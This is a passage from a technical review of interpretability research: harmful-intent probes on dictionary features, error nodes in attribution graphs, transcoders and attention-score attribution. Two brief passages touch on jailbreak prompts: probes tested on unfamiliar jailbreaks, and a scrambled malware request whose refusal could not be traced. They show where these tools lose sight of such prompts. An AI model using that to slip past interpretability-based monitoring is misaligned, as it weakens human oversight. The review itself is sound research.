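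In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar comparison for harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including some with unfamiliar jailbreaks (instructions meant to get around a model's refusals). A probe on the full activation was almost perfect even on the new prompts. The best single feature did worse, although further training of the dictionary on chat data narrowed the gap. Probes on several features were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but did worse than the full probe on the new ones. They had expected the opposite, thinking that a probe with few features would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

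The error term seems to account for little of this gap. A probe on the whole reconstruction did only slightly worse than one on the original activation, so most of the information about harmful intent survived in the reconstruction but was not concentrated in a few features. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows how this can happen in a simple linear autoencoder. Rotating its features changes neither the reconstruction nor the performance of a probe that uses all of them. But after the rotation, a concept that one feature carried may be split among several, and a probe on any one of them may fail.

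Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested feature-based probes on many more datasets, including some with few examples or wrong labels, and found that the probes did not consistently beat simpler methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor stand-in for usefulness on practical tasks.

Marks, the first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, disputes that such experiments test whether a dictionary is complete. He argues that even if a dictionary divided activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a probe on a few of those concepts might not generalize better than a probe on the full activation. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. In that case, the dictionary could be working as intended while the probe combines many concepts into one classification.

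Dictionaries can still be useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. Unlike a probe, a dictionary doesn't require researchers to name a concept in advance and label examples of it. Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend this use in their 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Discovery works even with a very incomplete dictionary, because researchers can check a feature they have found however many others are missing. To conclude that a concept is absent, however, they would need evidence that the dictionary would have shown it if it were present.

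Smith and colleagues found that, in their own data, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. When they checked the prompts, they saw that only the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. They then removed several accidental differences of this kind, which probably helped the full probes too, since those could have learned the same shortcuts. Simpler tools can sometimes reveal such flaws too. Kantamneni and Engels found similar ones in datasets by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest.

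## Error nodes in feature circuits and attribution graphs

When researchers build a circuit from dictionary features, they usually keep the error term in the graph as an *error node*, so that later layers still receive their true input. How much the error nodes weaken the explanation depends on how much of the behaviour passes through them and on whether the errors would change if the features changed.

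### Feature circuits for subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested feature circuits on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. In one of their four tasks, the model receives a phrase such as "The athlete that the managers like" and should continue with "does", not "do", because the subject is "athlete". They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. Both the features at each token position and the error terms are nodes.

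They defined a node's importance as how much the difference in log probability between the two verb forms changes when the node's value is replaced with its value on a matching phrase with a plural subject (resample ablation). Measuring this exactly would take a separate run for every node, so they estimated it from gradients and kept the nodes whose estimated importance was above a threshold.

In feature circuits, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. But an error node in this model is a vector of 512 numbers, so it can carry far more information than one neuron. Marks and colleagues therefore call the comparison unfair, and they repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance any circuit could reach. Removing the errors of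 the attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

The quality of the autoencoders partly explains the difference. Replacing a residual-stream activation with its reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer. The increase was 0.06 to 0.15 for an MLP output and 0.01 to 0.05 for an attention output. The position of the error also matters, because an MLP error affects only what one block adds, while the residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far. Ablating the residual-stream error deletes whatever the features missed from all earlier blocks.

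The error nodes were not sufficient for the task either. Removing only a few features eliminated the model's performance, even with every error node left in place. Because performance depends on both, no single percentage can describe how much of the behaviour is due to the features.

The circuit that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand is even smaller, with 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21 for phrases like the one about the athlete. In their account, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs, while others carry this information past the words "that the managers like". This account may well be correct, but it covers only about a fifth of the model's preference for the right verb.

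Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, repeated the search with a different attribution method, which treats attention weights and several other nonlinear quantities as constants. They again needed about 100 features to recover most of the performance and roughly 1,500 neurons to recover half, and removing the residual-stream errors again did the most damage. The pattern therefore does not depend on the attribution method, but it could still depend on the particular autoencoders, because they used the same ones on the same model.

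### Circuits without an error term

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues argued that the figure of 1,500 neurons, which had made features look necessary for small circuits, came from a comparison that used the wrong neurons. An MLP's nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, and its second matrix then mixes the units. Earlier researchers had used the coordinates of this mixed output as their neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching to the hidden units made the circuits for subject-verb agreement about 100 times smaller. Ranking the units with RelP closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

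These circuits have no error term, but they include only MLP neurons, so the attention heads ran as usual during the test. Neurons can also be harder to label than features. In the study by Marks and colleagues, human raters gave the features in an agreement circuit an average interpretability score of 62 out of 100 and the neurons 30. However, those neurons included output coordinates of the kind that Arora and colleagues advise against using.

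### How to build an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* covers a single prompt rather than a whole task. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed the method and applied it to an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They began by training a *cross-layer transcoder*. Unlike in an ordinary transcoder, which covers a single MLP, a feature here reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xˡ is the input to the MLP at layer l and yˡ is its output, then

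aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σₖ W_decᵏ→ˡ aᵏ, for all layers k up to and including l

JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold. The training objective has the same two parts as a sparse autoencoder's, but it sums the reconstruction error over all layers. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its normalized reconstruction error was 11.5 percent. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active, and its error was 21.7 percent.

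The *replacement model* uses ŷ in place of every MLP output. Its attention blocks work normally, but each layer receives slightly wrong inputs, and the errors build up. For the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

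Matching only half of the original model's answers is not enough to explain a particular prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues built a corrected replacement, the *local replacement model*, for each prompt they studied. They ran the original model on the prompt, recorded its attention patterns and normalization divisors, and held these fixed. They also recorded the error ε = y − ŷ at every layer and token position and added it back as a constant.

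In this model, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. The input to a feature is therefore a plain sum of contributions, and these are the edges of the graph:

edge from s to t = (strength of feature s) × (change in t's input per unit of s)

The nodes of an attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible output tokens. For example, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph for this prompt, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote each word's first letter, and these activate features that promote "DAG".

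### Exact agreement on the prompt

The local replacement model reproduces every activation and every logit of the original on its prompt. This sounds like strong support for the graph, but it follows from the construction, because

ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y

whatever ŷ is. A transcoder with no features at all would have ŷ = 0. The error nodes would then contain the full output of every MLP, and the agreement would still be perfect. The same holds for a transcoder with random features.

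Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may use different mechanisms. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point but departs from it further away. For example, the tangent to x² at x = 3 has the right value there but gives −9 instead of 0 at x = 0. The comparison slightly overstates how well the local replacement model matches the original, because a tangent also has the right slope at the chosen point. Adding a constant error corrects the transcoder's output but doesn't change its slope, which is not guaranteed to match the MLP's.

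### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of errors. Both start by converting the edges into shares:

share of u in v = |edge from u to v| / (sum of |edge| over all inputs of v)

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Every path traced back from the output ends at either a prompt token or an error node, because only these nodes have no inputs. The *replacement score* is the fraction of total path strength that comes from paths ending at prompt tokens. The *completeness score* is the average share of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. It differs from the completeness of a circuit, which is measured by ablation.

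In a graph where every node receives 80 percent of its input from features or tokens and 20 percent from errors, completeness is 0.8 regardless of the graph's depth. But the replacement score falls as paths get longer. It is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if every path from the prompt to the output has two steps, and 0.41 if every path has four.

For a prompt that the research model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was 0.78 and replacement was 0.37. So errors made up almost the same share of each node's input in both cases, but far less of the output traced back to the prompt with separate transcoders.

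Path length probably accounts for most of this. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40, both close to the reported replacement scores. This calculation is rough and mixes two prompts, but it suggests that cross-layer features can raise the replacement score mainly by shortening paths, even if the original model uses the longer ones.

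Both scores also ignore the sign of each input. If a node receives +5 and −4 from two features and +1 from an error, the error supplies 10 percent of the total by absolute value but half of the net input of +2. So a high score doesn't mean the error is too small to change the result.

The scores usually describe the full graph, which is too large to read. Ameisen and colleagues prune it and count everything they remove as error. On one acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 for the 55 nodes left after default pruning, and 0.58 for 27 nodes. They present their findings in simplified diagrams that leave out still more, and they did not measure how much of the output those diagrams account for.

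### When an error depends on the features

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. To see what this hides, consider an invented model that answers yes when a score is positive and no when it is negative. On one prompt, the error contributes +0.5 to the score and the features contribute +1.5, made up of +1.8 from one group and −0.3 from the rest. We want to know what happens if we remove that group.

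| | Group | Other features | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | +1.8 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Group removed, error stays fixed | 0 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Group removed, error responds | 0 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

If the error does not depend on the group, the model still answers yes. If most of the error depends on the group, the error falls to +0.1 and the answer becomes no. The group's full effect is then 2.2, not the 1.8 shown in the graph. Both cases produce the same graph, so readers can't tell from it which one is true.

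Errors will often respond in this way. The error at a layer is the MLP's output minus the transcoder's output, and both depend on the residual stream, to which earlier features have contributed. For a small change Δx in the input,

Δε ≈ (J_MLP − J_transcoder) Δx

where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how strongly each output responds to each input. Holding the error fixed amounts to assuming that Δε is zero, which is safe only if the two Jacobians agree along the direction of the change.

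Error nodes can have inputs. Marks and colleagues also estimate edges into error nodes, by following gradients through the original model. In the example, such an edge would show that the group influences the error, but not what the error represents. Adding these edges to an attribution graph would require linearly approximating the MLP itself, the component that the transcoder was supposed to replace. Researchers can instead remove the group in the original model and measure the error again.

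### Perturbation tests

Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. In a chain from feature A to B to C to an output token, the experiment nearly always reproduces the direct effect of A on B, because that effect is a fixed linear quantity and the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed in the experiment, as they do in the graph. Only the effects on C and on the output can contradict the graph.

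When each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts was ablated, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. Few pairs of features had a large predicted influence but no effect, or a large effect but no predicted influence, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which.

A stricter test compares how the local replacement model and the original model respond to the same disturbance. One layer after the disturbance, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer. The direction of the changes became gradually less accurate. Their size could be badly wrong, and the errors in size were worse with larger dictionaries.

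Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalization divisors cause much of the error in size. Error nodes may also contribute, because the comparison holds them constant in the replacement model but lets the outputs of the original MLPs change.

The researchers' interventions on particular prompts often succeeded, but many were drastic. To change the output, they often had to set features to a negative multiple of their original value, because setting them to zero had too little effect. They also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. These experiments are better evidence for the direction of the claimed effects than for their size.

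### A refusal that researchers could not trace

On some prompts, error nodes leave almost nothing to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues studied a request, written with scrambled spelling and random capital letters, for malware that would search for passwords. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active just before its answer. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

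The transcoder was trained on little text of this kind and probably reconstructed it badly. This is a problem for anyone using the graphs to study prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, because these prompts are often unusual by design. The gap is at least visible here, since the graph consists largely of unlabeled nodes.

### Features that matter by being inactive

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, and nothing in the graph marks the omission. Yet a model's answer can depend on a feature that another feature has switched off. Ameisen and colleagues found an example while studying hallucination in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for familiar people or answerable questions suppress the model's "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan but not one about the invented Michael Batkin, researchers need to know what kept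 the "can't answer" features inactive for Jordan.

In a made-up version, a "can't answer" feature receives +2 from general features of a question and −3 from a feature for a famous name. Its total input is −1, so it stays at zero. An edge's strength is proportional to the activity of the feature it starts from, so every edge leaving the "can't answer" feature is also zero. The graph could have no errors and perfect replacement and completeness scores, and still omit the suppression that allows the model to answer.

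Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect it matters. Ameisen and colleagues found candidates by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and looking for features active in at least one prompt. This works when someone can think of the right comparison. The transcoder has tens of millions of inactive features on any prompt, and most are irrelevant. One proposal is to ablate active features and list the inactive ones that switch on as a result.

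### Repeated steps that cross-layer features hide

A graph can also misrepresent the order in which things happen. Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder with a separate transcoder for each layer on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the research model completes with "Denmark". With the separate transcoders, the graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer that write to many later layers at once.

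The cross-layer graph is easier to read, and one missing feature is less likely to break a long chain. But it doesn't show an interaction that appeared in the longer graph, where Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two kinds of features then strengthened each other from layer to layer.

Some invented numbers show why that matters. Let a Copenhagen signal c start at 1 and a Denmark signal d at 0, and let each layer add half of each signal to the other:

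| Layer | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.625 |

A single early Copenhagen feature could add the right amount to both signals at every layer and reproduce the table perfectly. The two explanations lead to different results if we delete the Denmark signal after layer 2. If the signals reinforce each other, the deletion stops the reinforcement and c stays at 1.25 in layer 3. In the cross-layer version, the early feature still adds its usual 0.5, so c rises to 1.75.

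Separate transcoders also only approximate the original model, so the loop they show may not exist in it. Ameisen and colleagues say that the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to the extent that the original model does contain the loop. Training favors the cross-layer transcoder's shortcut either way, because one early feature that writes to seven layers counts as a single active feature instead of the seven in a chain.

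### Whether better transcoders solve the problem

Smaller reconstruction errors would leave less of the graph unexplained. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) compared four methods of choosing which features of a cross-layer transcoder are active. They trained one transcoder with each method on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, and used each transcoder to build attribution graphs for the same 100 prompts. Their own method allows a fixed total of 360 active features per token and lets training determine how many each layer gets.

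| Method | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The new method is best on every measure, but the improvement is modest. Even in its graphs, about 38 percent of the influence on the output comes from errors. JumpReLU has the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features. Researchers can therefore raise the score by making graphs bigger, without reconstructing the MLPs more accurately.

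The errors are also concentrated in the middle of the model. When every layer had the same number of features, they left 5 to 12 percent of the variance unexplained in the first few layers and over 40 percent in layers 15 to 19. The new method moves features toward these layers but lowers the error there by less than 2 percentage points.

Increasing the size of the dictionary reduces the error slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that the unexplained variance falls by about 11 percent of its value each time the number of features doubles. If that trend continued far beyond the sizes they tested, halving the unexplained variance would take a dictionary roughly 76 times as large.

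Even if the error were smaller, the features might not match what the MLP computes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders, each covering a single layer, and found that many of their features are copies of single MLP neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. These copies are a minority of the features in most dictionaries, but they fire so often that they account for about half or more of all feature activity in late layers. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40 percent of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders.

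The remaining features looked less reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Of a million features in one transcoder, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other, and roughly half of those were copies of neurons. Many of the other features had barely moved from their random starting directions under at least one of the two training methods.

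They also compared Jacobians, which helps show whether errors stay fixed. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP's. The copies of neurons alone also reached about 0.3, while the remaining features reached about 0.05. At a cosine similarity of 0.3, the difference between two matrices is at least 95 percent as large as either one, so the error at this layer must respond strongly to some changes in the input. However, this comparison counts all directions equally, including ones along which real activations hardly vary, so the match may be better for the changes that matter in practice.

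Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced each MLP with only its most active neurons and trained a linear map to correct the result. This replacement explained much less of the variance in the MLP's output than transcoders did, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Transcoders therefore seem to reconstruct some parts of the MLP's output that make little difference to the model's predictions.

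Transcoders do have advantages over neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, while neurons almost never did. On a prompt about the Russian word for "red", the model used three neurons that also respond to unrelated things, and the transcoder combined neurons into features with a clearer meaning. It is still uncertain whether the model itself uses such combinations as units.

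The evidence about cross-layer transcoders is thinner. In two public examples, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections do not match the original computation. But a feature that correctly summarizes several neurons in different layers would also not closely resemble any one of them. Interventions in the original model would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

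## Attention patterns held fixed in attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed, so their attribution graphs can show that a head copied information from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the first token.

Holding attention patterns fixed keeps attribution linear, so the contributions of earlier features add up. If the patterns could change, one feature's contribution would depend on which others were active. Ameisen and colleagues mostly chose case studies in which attention was not the decisive step. They also found many prompts for which their graphs were "essentially useless" because they left attention unexplained.

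### A head with two tokens to choose from

Suppose a head can attend to two tokens. A query feature at the current position matches a key feature at the first token and gives that token an attention score of 2. The second token has a score of 0. The softmax function turns these scores into weights:

weight of the first token = e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88

The second token gets the remaining 0.12. If the head copies +1 from the first token and −1 from the second, its output is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76.

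If we remove the query feature, both scores are 0, both weights are 0.5, and the output is 0, so the whole output depends on this feature. But when the weights are held fixed at 0.88 and 0.12, the feature's contribution is zero. The graph attributes the output only to the features that supplied the copied values, with contributions of +0.88 and −0.12.

These two numbers are correct for the fixed attention pattern, but the query feature is missing from the findings. No error node marks the gap, and the replacement and completeness scores can't reveal it because they count only the edges in the graph.

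In the graph for the National Digital Analytics Group, the word "National" had hardly any influence on the answer "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph doesn't explain because it holds attention patterns fixed.

### Graphs that skip the main step

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the original attribution graph, features for "Sally" at its first occurrence connect directly to the output "Sally" and to features that promote it. The graph therefore attributes the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model repeated that word rather than another.

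Researchers already had a better explanation for much smaller models. In transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs, induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In this prompt, that token is "Sally", which followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be considered a step backward on this prompt.

The mechanism is harder to guess for a multiple-choice question. The prompt asks what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers B. The graph traces this answer to the token "B" and to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

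Ameisen and colleagues searched manually and found three features that are active on the correct option of multiple-choice questions. They showed through interventions that these features matter. They guessed that the last token's query matches the "correct answer" features, so that heads attend to the correct option and copy its letter. They could not test this guess with the graph, because it contains no queries or keys.

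### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing information four months later. Before the softmax, and leaving aside normalization and positional encoding, a head's score for attending from position t to position s is

score(t, s) = xₜᵀ W_QK xₛ

where xₜ and xₛ are the residual streams at the two positions and W_QK is the product of the head's query and key matrices. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other one stays the same. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to split both vectors into features, a constant b and an error. If fᵢ and gⱼ are the feature strengths at positions t and s, and the v's are the feature directions, multiplying out gives

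score(t, s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + terms that contain b or an error

Kamath and colleagues call the terms of this sum *QK attributions*. Each one pairs a query-side feature with a key-side feature, and it is zero if either feature is inactive. In the two-token example, a single pair would account for the score of 2. The terms always add up to the true score, but only because they include the errors.

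With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 terms for a single pair of tokens, one for each pair of features. The list may still be readable if a few pairs dominate. *Interactions between crosscoder features* calculates the coefficients for an attention head and finds that most are small and one pair is far stronger than any other.

Researchers also need to know which heads to examine. For an edge from a source feature at position s to a target feature at position t, the *head loading* of head h is

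loading(h) = aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ W_OVʰ vₛ) · Aʰ(t, s)

The a's are the strengths of the two features, the v's are now their directions, and Aʰ(t, s) is the head's attention weight. The loading measures how much of the edge passes through that head.

Head loadings are impractical to calculate in a graph of transcoder features because two features several layers apart can interact through many chains of heads. With 12 heads per layer and the option of bypassing each layer, five layers allow 13⁵ = 371,293 routes, even if we ignore the token positions in between.

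Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans a single layer and passes through at most one head at a time. This meant they could no longer treat the MLPs as linear, so an edge through an MLP may hold only for the prompt being studied. They had also tried two ways of adding attention features to the graph, but reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

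### How the model gets from "Aunt" to "Sally"

In the Aunt Sally prompt, a small set of heads carries "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their attention scores combine a match that favours any name with one that favours the names of aunts and uncles.

The second kind requires the "Sally" position to contain the information that Sally is an aunt, which other heads put there earlier. Query features for first names at "Sally" match key features for titles that precede a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", so these earlier heads attend to "Aunt" and copy information from it.

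To test this account, Kamath and colleagues scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the calculation of attention scores in the 3 to 10 percent of heads with high loadings. The information those heads could copy from "Sally" stayed the same. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. The test isolates the features' effect on attention scores, which is set to zero when attention patterns are held fixed.

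The researchers think they had to change so many heads because of self-repair. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

Several pairs of query and key features can match in parallel. If the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". Query features for "Mary" match key features for "the token after Mary", and features for the name of an aunt or uncle also match each other. Pairs that mix the two kinds contribute little. Kamath and colleagues call even this description a dramatic oversimplification. They also didn't study the role of position, which should matter when a text mentions several people with titles.

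QK attributions also clarified how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds opposites, as when it completes *Le contraire de "petit" est* with "grand". The original graph had edges from features for smallness to features for largeness, and the researchers had guessed that special heads invert a word's meaning. QK attributions showed that these heads' attention scores depend on "opposite" features on the query side. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed those features, the model predicted "petit" itself or French words with a similar meaning, such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

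*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar result for a model given extra training to make its attention sparse. On a prompt about the opposite of "large", five query-key pairs in late layers carried 80 percent of the attribution from the "large" features to the answer "small". The same analysis of the original model gave a much more complicated circuit, so the extra training may partly explain the simpler circuit.

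### Where error nodes hid the next step

For the multiple-choice question, QK attributions supported much of the earlier guess. The heads that carry the letter attend to options with active "correct answer" features. Part of the attention score comes from a constant on the query side, which biases these heads toward correct answers on any prompt. The score rises further when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.

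Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. In some runs, they also added these features to option A or C. They changed the features only on the key side. They report that the changes in the model's answer confirmed the mechanism.

This explains why the heads attend to option B, but not how the model identifies 1945 as the year the war ended. The "correct answer" features seem to draw on two other sets of features. Those on the "1945" token represent it as the year World War II ended, and those on tokens in the question represent the end of the war. The connections between the tokens run through error nodes, so the researchers could not trace this earlier part of the computation any further.

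### A guess about bananas

Kamath and colleagues also asked the model to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answers yes, and it answers no when "red" replaces "yellow". They expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the stated colour.

In the graph, edges led to "Yes" from a feature for plausible properties of things, and to "No" from a feature for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from features on the word "banana", many of them fairly generic noun features. These inputs differed somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers.

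Different heads carried the edges in each case. The researchers call one group *concordance heads* and the other *discordance heads*. The query at the colour word contains either yellow or red features, and the key at "banana" contains banana features. Yellow paired with banana raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, while red paired with banana does the reverse. The colour influences the answer by determining which heads attend to "banana", so a graph with fixed attention can't show the colour's role.

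In the prompt with "yellow", the researchers strengthened a red feature and weakened a yellow one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads then attended to "banana" less, the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed from yes to no. Rescaling the output of a single head of either type could also reverse the answer.

Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads required a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. This may be because several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement, while a single mismatch is enough to reject it.

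The same heads seem to check arithmetic. The concordance heads attend more strongly from "23" to "5" in "18+5=23" than from "23" to "6" in the false statement "18+6=23". The queries contain a feature for numbers that are five apart. Again, the researchers found no clear sign that the model first calculates the sum.

The interventions are good evidence that checking agreement directly can determine the answer, but weaker evidence that the model never works out the colour or the sum, because the researchers looked for that step in graphs that still had error nodes. The eigenvalues of W_QK provide further support for direct checking and do not depend on the feature dictionary. They tend to be positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads, so similar content at the two positions tends to raise the score in concordance heads and lower it in discordance heads.

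### From attention scores to attention weights

QK attributions explain attention scores, but the attention weights depend on the differences between tokens' scores. If another signal in the two-token head adds 3 to both scores, they become 5 and 3, but the weights remain 0.88 and 0.12. A list of contributions to the first token's score would rank this signal above the feature that contributes 2, although only that feature affects where the head attends.

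Kamath and colleagues calculate attributions for every position, so a careful reader could notice that the signal cancels out. But they don't yet have an automatic way to find which features keep a head from attending to other tokens.

The ACC++ method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) takes the competition into account. It divides the input to a head into small signals, each the output of one earlier component along one direction of the head's QK matrix. It then removes the most influential signals one at a time, recalculating all of the head's weights at the current position after each removal, until the weight on the chosen token falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit, and the same procedure then traces their sources.

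An earlier version of the method used a linear approximation in place of the softmax, and Franco and colleagues found that this added spurious components. With the new version, the average circuit on the indirect-object task shrank from 205 to 85 nodes in GPT-2 small and from 688 to 87 in Gemma-2 2B. The new version also defines the signals more precisely, so dropping the approximation does not account for the whole reduction. The procedure removes signals greedily, so it may not find the smallest sufficient set.

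Letting gradients pass through the softmax, instead of holding the attention pattern fixed, can still miss large effects. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that gradients tend to underestimate the effect of an ablation when the softmax is *saturated*, meaning nearly all the weight is already on one token. A small change in the attention score then makes almost no difference, even if removing the score entirely would make a large one.

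The two-token head shows how large the mistake can be. If the first token's score is z and the second's is 0, the output is tanh(z/2), and its gradient with respect to z is ½(1 − tanh²(z/2)). Multiplying this gradient by z estimates how much of the output depends on the feature behind the score.

| Score of the first token | Credit with fixed attention | Gradient × score | Actual effect of removing the feature |
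|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.005 | 1.00 |

At a score of 8, the gradient estimate is almost 200 times too small. The estimate shrinks as a feature more firmly determines where the head attends, so a search that ranks features by gradients could discard the most important one.

Integrated gradients, which Franco and colleagues use to rank signals, avoid the problem in this example. They average the gradient over all scores between 0 and the actual score, which gives 0.76 and 1.00.

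### Replacing attention heads with simpler ones

Even a correct explanation of one head's attention can be hard to interpret, because a head may do several jobs and several heads may share a single job. Researchers call this *attention superposition*. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, looked for it in an 18-layer model by training features that move information between tokens. When each feature could use only one head, reaching the same accuracy required two to four times as many active features.

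Jermyn and colleagues first tried to train a wide layer of simple heads to imitate an ordinary attention layer, but they ran into training problems they could not solve. They then tried to reconstruct the attention patterns themselves from matched pairs of query and key features. With the simplest kind of pair, they struggled to bring the normalized error down to about 0.25 without using too many features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features did not help.

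In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement layer called Lorsa. Each of its heads reads one direction from earlier tokens and writes one direction at the current token. Only the most active heads contribute to the output at each position. Like a transcoder, Lorsa is trained to match the original layer's output as closely as possible.

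| For each layer of Llama-3.1-8B | Original attention | Lorsa |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 32 | about 32,000 |
| Heads active per token | 32 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 32 | 256 |
| Parameters | 64 million | 512 million |

Some Lorsa heads have specific roles. On the prompt "36+62=", three of them carry information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. In Pythia-160M, about a quarter of the Lorsa heads corresponded to a function spread across several original heads. In automated tests, Lorsa heads scored about as high on interpretability as sparse autoencoder features.

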